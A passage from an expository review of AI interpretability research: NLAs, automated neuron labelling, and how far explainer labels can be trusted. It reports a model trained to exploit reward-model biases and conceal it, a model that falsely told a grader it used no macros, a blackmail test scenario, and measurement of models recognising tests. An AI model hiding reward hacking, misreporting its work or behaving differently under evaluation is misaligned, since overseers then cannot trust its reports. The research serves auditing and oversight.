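Whole-activation readers can be tested similarly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores on all five improved as the NLAs trained, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. That NLA scored best of the three on four of the five tests, although it had the lowest FVE throughout. The NLAs are only loosely comparable, however, because each read a different model.

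These tests are fairly easy, since a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all of them. In a harder test, agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Anthropic had deliberately trained the model to exploit reward models, which score an AI's answers during its training. The model first read documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate and penalizing answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

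Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor. The researchers chose it because it did not know about the paper that introduced the trained model. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. At the end it submitted a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded.

To win, a report had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. It could name the Oxford study, cite training data that described the biases, or show that the model's internals labelled its own behaviour as a case of reward-model bias. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the grader's results matched their own. They then froze the rules and graded every run.

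Anthropic reports that the auditor won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no training data. It won less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without access to the training data. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no clear feature for the idea that connects them. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful one was mostly a complicated way to search for incriminating text. In the new test, they trained both the autoencoder and the NLA on general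 data.

The NLA had two advantages, however. It began as a copy of the trained model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. This would also be true in a real audit, but it means that what the NLA wrote about reward models might have come from its own weights rather than from the activations it was given. Some earlier activation readers produced facts from their own training in this way. The researchers also chose a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer would not have known which layer to choose.

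The difference between layers is some evidence against the memory explanation, because all of these NLAs started with the same knowledge. A more direct check would be to feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the successful NLA and see whether it still mentions the biases.

The grading rule may also have favoured NLAs. The researchers found that an older rule undervalued reports based on evidence from a model's internals, so they extended it to give credit for that evidence. This is reasonable when the motive is known, but in a real audit, a description that mentions reward-model bias could be one of many suspicious statements, most of them confabulated.

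A low success rate needn't be a problem if auditors can repeat the work. At 12% per run, the chance of at least one win in ten independent runs is

$$1-0.88^{10} \approx 0.72$$

At a 3% success rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent reports is right is only 0.26. Even if one is right, someone would have to pick it out without a grader who knows the answer. The success rates also don't measure how often an auditor with an NLA would report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

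Searching the training data was sometimes a better strategy. Auditors that could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents, often found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". NLAs gave these auditors no benefit. Auditors with access to *all* the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the misalignment to come from. NLAs helped this second group. In general, NLAs didn't help auditors find significantly more odd habits, but made it easier to connect a habit to its cause.

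### Causes confirmed afterwards

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, a problem whose cause nobody had planted. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but descriptions from earlier in the prompt already referred to Russian, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

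Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. These references were so persistent, and so often came before any plausible clue, that the researchers suspected faulty training data. Perhaps someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for subtle signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

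This is probably the best evidence that an NLA can help explain a problem nobody planted. The descriptions led to a specific prediction about something outside the model that could have been wrong. People still had to think of the translation error. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a firmer test of whether those examples caused the behaviour.

In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA, the model had already worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this by tracing which sparse autoencoder features had influenced the output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and the model drew on that earlier answer more than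 on the tool's result.

The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. That may be right, but the tracing confirmed only the part about arithmetic.

### When only the direction can be checked

For some questions, nobody can find out the answer, even afterwards. Anthropic wants to know whether its models suspect that a safety test is a test, because a model that does might behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes mention this suspicion, but they could also have it without mentioning it. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a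 test, but the NLA's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response. A grader then searched the resulting descriptions for references to a test or benchmark, and a response counted as showing awareness if the grader found a reference in any of its 50 descriptions. Two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

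Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding and in 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. On ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data, the figure was under 1%. Awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a suspicion in writing.

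These percentages depend a lot on the choice of 50 tokens. If each description had an independent chance *q* of a positive result, the share of responses counted as aware would be

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

A *q* of 0.1% gives about 5%, and a *q* of 0.6% gives about 26%. Very rare errors in the descriptions or the grading could therefore produce a sizeable percentage, so the comparison with ordinary conversations matters more than the percentage alone. In a separate sample of 50 internal Anthropic coding sessions, the measure flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations. The NLA had correctly detected the topic of testing, but the model was not being tested.

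The researchers could not check the model's belief, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they did something that should change the belief. Besides comparing tests with real use, they tried two other changes:

- They steered the model with a direction taken from the difference between a prompt that mentions testing and one that doesn't. On all six evaluations, steering towards testing raised the measure and steering away lowered it.
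- They had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

This is decent evidence that the NLA detects something related to testing, but weaker evidence about what the model believes. The steering direction comes from text about testing, so adding it may make the activations more about testing whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Šekrst and Geld's objection to the experiment with rewards and penalties applies here too. The rewritten prompts also look less like exam questions, which could affect the NLA's descriptions, though the researchers designed the grader to ignore descriptions that mention only a task's format.

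The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA revealed them. The short passage where it did so usually fell outside the 50 tokens, but even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparisons, so a result of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

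The researchers considered asking the model whether a conversation was a test, but the model could then work out an answer it had not thought of before, and a deceptive model could lie. An NLA that receives only one activation has less opportunity to work out a new answer. The researchers think it may also report honestly even when the model would not, but nobody can confirm this for beliefs that have no independent record.

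### What designers can plant

Someone has to specify a concept before planting it. Singh and colleagues' 54 topics were all short phrases that already described a collection of texts. The concepts in FIND came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and Rott Shaham and colleagues were limited to simple concepts that their image-recognition system could find. Every concept in these tests therefore has a human description, which may not exist for concepts in an ontology that an AI has developed itself.

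Concepts that are easy to plant may also be easy to find. The motive in the audit is more abstract than stripes or mathematics, but the model had learned about it from documents in plain English. Those documents supplied a phrase for what the model was doing, and the NLA could use that phrase. A motive that developed through rewards alone might not come with one.

The arithmetic functions in FIND come closest to testing unfamiliar concepts. A smooth drop around 5.7, for example, can be described exactly but has no everyday name. GPT-4's success rate on such functions was only 33%, far below its scores for describing concepts and facts. Much of that difference may come from the stricter test. To check this, it would be worth planting more rules that people can define precisely but have no word for, and scoring them the same way as familiar concepts.

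## Whether stronger explainers will do better, and on which concepts

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a newer explainer might explain FIND's arithmetic functions easily. When OpenAI released its first labels, it predicted that "we will find better explanations" as models become more intelligent. Several teams have since compared weaker and stronger explainers, and their results mostly support the prediction for familiar concepts. But the gains are uneven, and some of the apparent improvement in labelling comes from better checking.

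### Larger explainers and larger subjects

Bills and colleagues varied the sizes of the explainer, simulator and subject models. As Atkinson and Feucht summarise the results, scores rose slowly as the explainer grew. Larger simulators also did better, though not as well as people. But scores fell sharply as the subject model grew, and OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

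Paulo and colleagues looked at writing and judging separately. They compared labels by three models and a person, then compared three models as judges of the same labels. These are the median scores:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Labels by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
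| Labels by a person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Judging by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Judging by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Judging by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Replacing the small Llama with the large one improved labeling and simulation about equally. Replacing the large Llama with Claude hardly changed the quality of the labels but improved simulation. If Claude had taken over both jobs at once, the simulation score would have risen mostly because of the better simulator, but someone might have credited the labels.

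Paulo and colleagues concluded that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off. They had tuned their prompt for Llama, so Claude might have written better labels with a prompt tuned for it. But other changes also made little difference. Fuzzing scores went from 0.73 to 0.76 when the explainer saw 40 passages instead of 10, and 60 passages brought no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help. When explainers work from passages like these, the features themselves may have been the main limit on label quality.

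### Machine labels that outscore human ones

A small explainer can do much better if it writes many labels and a scorer picks the best. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this approach to label all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini first wrote 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and a small simulator trained for the purpose scored them. The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini to write labels like the highest-scoring ones. The improved explainer wrote 25 labels for every neuron, and the simulator again chose the best. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

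For one neuron, the candidate labels included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. An explainer that wrote only one label could easily have produced the one that scored 0.01.

The researchers compared these labels with those of a human expert, the best of four they had tried. The expert labelled 100 neurons from the same passages and could test drafts on the simulator. On new passages, the machine's labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The machine did better on 75 of the 100 neurons.

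The simulator had been trained on labels from a similar explainer, which might have favoured the machine. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 70B as the simulator. The machine still did better, averaging 0.38 against the expert's 0.34 and winning on 65 neurons. But changing the simulator moved both averages by more than 0.2, several times the difference between the machine and the expert. Two teams using different simulators could therefore give the same labels scores of 0.61 and 0.38.

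The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the machine had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert wrote about three labels in under four minutes. Most of the scoring passages came from each neuron's strongest activations, so a label could score well without covering the weaker ones. The result shows that machines can match a careful person at this particular task, at far lower cost.

Other comparisons had different results. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 in OpenAI's study. In Paulo and colleagues' study, a person did better than the model on simulation and about as well on the other scores. Atkinson and Feucht mention that SASC, which Singh and colleagues built with GPT-3, outscored human labels for features of BERT, though on a score that SASC itself uses. SASC and the explainer from Choi and colleagues both use a score to choose among several candidate labels, which probably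 explains much of their success.

Choi and colleagues found that this kind of search has diminishing returns. The average score of the best label rose quickly over the first few attempts, then flattened out along a predictable curve. Training the model helped more than extra attempts did. With 50 attempts, the trained GPT-4o mini reached a score that the untrained one would need about 150 attempts to match.

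### Newer models, feedback and experiments

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared labels by GPT-4o mini, Neuronpedia's default explainer, with labels by two much more capable models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also trained their own explainer. The same judge model ran all the tests, so better checking can't explain the differences.

The first column below shows how often a text written from the label activated the feature strongly. The other two use Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests of whether a label fits a feature's inputs and its effects on the output. The figures are averages over six layers, two from each of three subject models:

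| Explainer | Texts that activate the feature | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 57% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 71% | 63% |
| Trained explainer | 49% | 74% | 67% |

The two stronger general models wrote clearly better labels for a feature's inputs, so the levelling off that Paulo and colleagues saw was not a hard limit. The models' labels described its effects only slightly better, as in Puri and colleagues' comparison, presumably because a stronger model can't make up for evidence missing from the passages. Even with GPT-5's labels, most of the texts failed to activate the feature strongly.

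The explainer built by He and colleagues beat GPT-5 on average, although it was a copy of the subject model, with between 8 and 27 billion parameters. It reads only the feature's direction, not passages. After some training on Neuronpedia's labels, it went through two rounds of further training. In each round, it wrote several candidate explanations per feature, and another model wrote texts from each one. The researchers then trained the explainer to imitate the candidate whose texts produced the highest activation and to avoid a plausible but weaker one.

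The trained explainer's lead in the table's first column is expected, because the reward is very close to what that column measures. Its lead on the output test is more impressive because the reward doesn't measure effects, though the feature's direction contains information about them.

Another weakness of the reward is that it counts only a label's best text. Suppose five texts written from one label each produce an activation of 8, while five from another produce 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9. The second label gets the higher reward, although four of its five texts don't activate the feature at all. One of the explainer's labels names the Dart programming language, two of its files or libraries and several technical terms. A text written from it activated the feature more strongly than any recorded passage, while one written from Neuronpedia's vague label about web development didn't activate it at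 all. The new label is clearly better, but this reward would favour a list of specific names even if most of them had nothing to do with the feature.

Explainers can also improve by running experiments. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used GPT-5 in two ways. In the ordinary method, it read a feature's top passages and wrote a label. In the other, it worked as an agent that made four guesses, wrote test sentences for each, measured the feature's activations and then accepted, rejected or revised the guesses. They tested ten features in each of four layers of three subject models. The table gives the averages for each layer, with the ordinary method first and the agent second:

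| Layer | Texts that activate the feature | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41%, 70% | 0.66, 0.78 |
| 7 | 37%, 70% | 0.63, 0.69 |
| 11 | 26%, 44% | 0.67, 0.70 |
| 23 | 16%, 50% | 0.60, 0.67 |

The agent raised the overall share of successful texts from 30% to 59% using the same model. Simulation scores rose much less. The agent practises writing sentences that activate the feature, so it isn't surprising that its labels help most with that task. Parkhamchuk and Payne used a different model and different tests, and their agent's labels did no better than standard ones. Both studies covered few features, so it is too early to say how much experiments help in general.

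Experiments do seem good at correcting labels that are too broad. The ordinary method labelled one feature as negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", saw no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a feature about locks in computer code, it tried "He turned the lock on the door" and found that ordinary locks didn't activate the feature.

Most of Han and colleagues' example features respond to particular words or parts of words, so one well-chosen sentence can rule out a guess about what a feature represents. A single sentence is less likely to settle whether a feature represents deception. The agent's labels can also be so precise that they are hard to read. One describes an "m-final subword detector" with a "vowel+m hierarchy", which few people would find more helpful than a handful of examples.

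GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may be able to use other kinds of evidence. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes a paper in which Rikiya Takehi and colleagues gave language models the raw weights of another model as text. They found that frontier models, especially GPT-6 Astra, could interpret and modify the weights. A model has to be tiny by current standards to fit in a prompt, but an explainer that can read weights has direct evidence of how a model computes something, which no collection of passages provides.

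### When the explainer is as advanced as its subject

In nearly all of these comparisons, the explainer was at least as capable as the model it explained. NLAs are closer to the case that matters for concept mapping because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two improve together. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed those for two less capable Claude models on most tests, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also varied the amount of training and other settings, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from capability.

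A copy of the subject model might even explain it better than a stronger outside model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) sets out the "privileged access hypothesis" that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The results of He and colleagues fit this hypothesis, since their explainers were copies of the subject models and beat GPT-5. But their explainers were also trained on feedback and GPT-5 was not, which could explain the result equally well.

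If the hypothesis is right, the best explainer for an advanced AI may be a modified copy of that AI. This would help keep assistants from falling behind the systems they study. But people who wanted the explanation because they didn't trust the AI would have to rely on something very similar to it.

### The argument for relying on future assistants

OpenAI hopes for better explanations in quite general terms, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues more specifically want to build what they call general activation language models. One model would read activations and answer any question about them, such as which earlier words shaped an activation or how steering the subject model in a certain way would change its behaviour. In principle, it could predict the result of an experiment without anyone having to run it. Another model would turn a written description into a direction for steering the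 subject model or detecting a concept.

Neither group sets out a full argument that this would solve concept mapping. Such an argument would need at least four premises:

- Explainers improve faster than the models they study become harder to describe.
- Labels with higher scores are more often true.
- Methods that work on familiar concepts also work on strange ones.
- Explainers try to give true answers, and not just answers that score well.

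### Whether explainers can keep ahead

Explainers have clearly improved since 2023, through more capable models, better training and experiments. There is less evidence about how quickly subject models become harder to describe. The most worrying result is the sharp fall in explanation scores that Bills and colleagues found in larger subject models, since the gain from a larger explainer could disappear if the subject grew too.

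However, their result may not apply to newer models. Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but Choi and colleagues got much higher scores for its neurons, even when they gave the explainer evidence in OpenAI's original format. This shows that size isn't the only thing that affects scores, but it doesn't prove that larger subjects are easier to explain, because, as they point out, the subject models and texts differed in many ways.

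There is also no obvious reason why each label should get harder to write as a model grows. A larger model has more units, so labelling all of them takes more work, but a feature for San Francisco could be as easy to recognise in a large model as in a small one. Any added difficulty would come from concepts that only the larger model has.

He and colleagues' results varied a lot. With GPT-5's labels, 49% of texts activated the feature strongly in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, but only 19% did in a layer of Gemma 2 27B. The larger model's dictionary also had eight times as many features, so the labels may have needed to be more specific.

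Nick Cammarata, who first had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, now thinks the problem is much smaller than it seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in early networks. He mostly blames flaws in the networks' design and weak tools for studying them. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also writes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

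OpenAI found that scores improved when the subject model used a different activation function, which fits this view. If Cammarata is right, the 2023 results may reflect an old model design more than a general trend, and explainers could do without sparse autoencoders, which miss some features and split others. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and being judged easy to interpret is a lower standard for a neuron than having a label that survives counterexamples.

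Training an activation language model to read activations in one way doesn't necessarily make it a good general reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA training would prepare a model to become an activation oracle. Oracles trained this way did better than ones with no preparation, but longer NLA training didn't steadily improve them. A simpler exercise, in which the model reproduces the words just before an activation, often worked as well and took less compute. But after two or three million examples of that exercise, the oracles sometimes tried to reproduce the text on one test instead of answering the question.

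### Whether higher scores mean truer labels

Scores contain information about labels, and stronger explainers do better on several different tests, which is decent evidence that their labels are more often true. The evidence is weaker when one explainer beats another on a single score. Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as explainers and found that their average detection scores were similar, but they differed substantially in which features came out as most interpretable, so someone who wants a few reliable labels can't choose them from one explainer's scores.

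Training an explainer on a score makes the score less trustworthy, because the explainer will learn to exploit whatever the score measures, including its mistakes. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn connections between labels and activations that make no sense to people, and then give higher scores to labels that are harder to understand. The clearest demonstration is the NLA that started from false guesses, which rebuilt activations well even though almost everything it wrote was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training even in ordinary NLAs.

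Researchers can reply that this problem is familiar in machine learning and can be handled by testing explainers on something they weren't trained for. Choi and colleagues did this by switching to an ordinary simulator. The machine's advantage over the expert shrank by about a third but didn't disappear, so most of it was probably real. The output test used by He and colleagues served a similar purpose.

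This reply is convincing for a single study but harder to apply to a whole field over many years, because researchers keep the methods that do well on popular tests and drop the others. A test can influence which explainers remain in use even if none were trained on it. The field will therefore need new tests from time to time, and at least some should involve people.

OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring label may describe only a correlation, which could fail on unfamiliar text. More passages from the same source won't reveal whether it does, but experiments might. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that evidence about causes is more reliable than correlations when conditions change.

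Stronger explainers should be better at finding hidden exceptions to a label. An explainer can discover that a feature ignores Serbian in Cyrillic letters only by testing that case, and a more capable model will probably generate more cases to test. Experiments that compare explainers should therefore measure how many hidden exceptions each one finds, as well as how well its labels predict ordinary text.

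Activation language models could be easier to check than NLAs in one respect. If a model predicts what an intervention will do, researchers can run a random sample of the interventions and count how often the predictions were right. A good record would justify relying on the model's other predictions of the same kind, but it would be weaker support for its answers about what the subject believes, because there is no experiment to settle those.

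### Whether familiar concepts are representative

The examples in these studies include contractions, programming libraries and words for land. Improvement on such features mostly shows that explainers are getting better at finding the right existing phrase. There may be no existing phrase for an advanced AI's own concepts.

People invent words for unfamiliar things, and assistants could help them do the same for an AI's concepts. Cammarata, for example, introduces the term "recursive generalization" for a pattern he sees in how neurons group things. An assistant could name a new concept, show where it applies, contrast it with near misses and describe how it affects the output. Researchers could then test the definition in the usual way, by asking people who had studied it to predict the unit's activations on new text. If these people predicted much better than people who hadn't studied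 it, they would have learned something true from the definition.

This is a good answer for concepts that people could learn with some effort. It doesn't help if a concept is too complicated for anyone to hold in mind, or if learning it would take years of study in a science that doesn't exist yet. In those cases, a person might still be able to use a partial description, such as a list of the concept's effects. Christiano and colleagues wanted answers only to questions that already make sense to people, so an assistant may not have to explain every strange concept. But it would still have to understand those concepts well enough to say what they imply about familiar ones.

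Labelling studies offer very little evidence on whether an explainer can understand something people don't and teach it to them, which concept mapping needs. OpenAI found many neurons that GPT-4 failed to understand but researchers could recognise as interesting, so people did better than the explainer in these cases.

A useful next step would be to compare explainers on features that people can recognise in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test but that still have poor labels. If GPT-5 labelled those features much better than GPT-4o mini, that would be the first real sign that stronger explainers help with concepts that are hard to put into words. If all the improvement came from easier features, averages like the ones above would overstate how much stronger explainers help with such concepts.

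In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that his team found sparse autoencoders quite good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simpler methods worked better when the team already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. This is encouraging for discovering strange behaviour, but less so for locating human values in a network, which starts from a known concept. It also doesn't settle the problem of unfamiliar concepts, because an unexpected explanation can still be easy to understand once someone has suggested it.

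### Whether explainers try to be right

An explainer's instructions and training may encourage something other than a true answer. Paulo and colleagues' prompt asks for a short description of what the passages have in common, so the explainer writes one even if they have nothing in common. They expect low scores to expose such labels afterwards. NLAs learn to help another model rebuild an activation, and oracles often guess when they lack the information to answer.

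Training on feedback could reduce guessing, but He and colleagues' method doesn't teach an explainer to flag features it can't explain. They kept only features for which at least one candidate label led to a strong activation, so the explainer was never trained on features for which it had no good answer. Han and colleagues' agent is better in this respect because it can reject all its guesses. For concept mapping, "no human concept fits this" may often be the most important thing an assistant could report, and researchers could start rewarding it now.

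A capable explainer with aims of its own might also mislead people deliberately, and good scores on ordinary features would not rule this out.

### When a conclusion needs many labels

So far, the question has been whether individual labels are true. A conclusion about a model's plans might depend on many of them. Suppose it depends on ten, and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is only

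$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Existing labels are often less reliable than that. Parkhamchuk and Payne accepted 31 of the 50 standard labels they checked, and at that rate ten labels would all be right less than 1% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to use several methods. If three methods judge each unit, each is right 90% of the time, and an auditor goes with the majority, then the majority is right with probability

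$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

The chance of getting all ten right rises to 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75, if the methods make their mistakes independently. If all three share half of their mistakes, the chance is only about 0.55.

Existing methods are far from independent. The explainer from He and colleagues was first trained on GPT-4o mini's labels, so it may have picked up some of the same mistakes. Many methods also share training text, subject models and judges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions generally agreed with sparse autoencoder features, which is reassuring because the two methods work so differently. But the descriptions were often more specific than the features, so the agreement was mostly about broad topics and did not confirm the details.

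Some conclusions hold even if several labels are wrong. If 40 out of 50 active neurons have labels related to medicine, the text is probably about medicine. Choi and colleagues built an interface that groups neurons with related labels. Their approach works less well when the labels are wrong in the same way. For example, they found that neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated text, so an auditor who trusted the whole group would have been confident in a wrong conclusion.

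Labels are safer when used only as hypotheses. A false label wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion if somebody checks it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already use NLAs this way, and Nanda wants researchers to test their ideas on objective tasks because they can very easily fool themselves in this kind of work.

Better explainers would be useful even in this limited role, since they would suggest more hypotheses worth checking. But people would still have to choose which activations to explain. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

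Some hypotheses can also be checked only in part. In one case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros (a kind of automated shortcut). It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. In the NLA's descriptions, this line was a way to mislead the grader. Anyone can read the script and confirm that the line was false, but the script doesn't show why the model wrote it.
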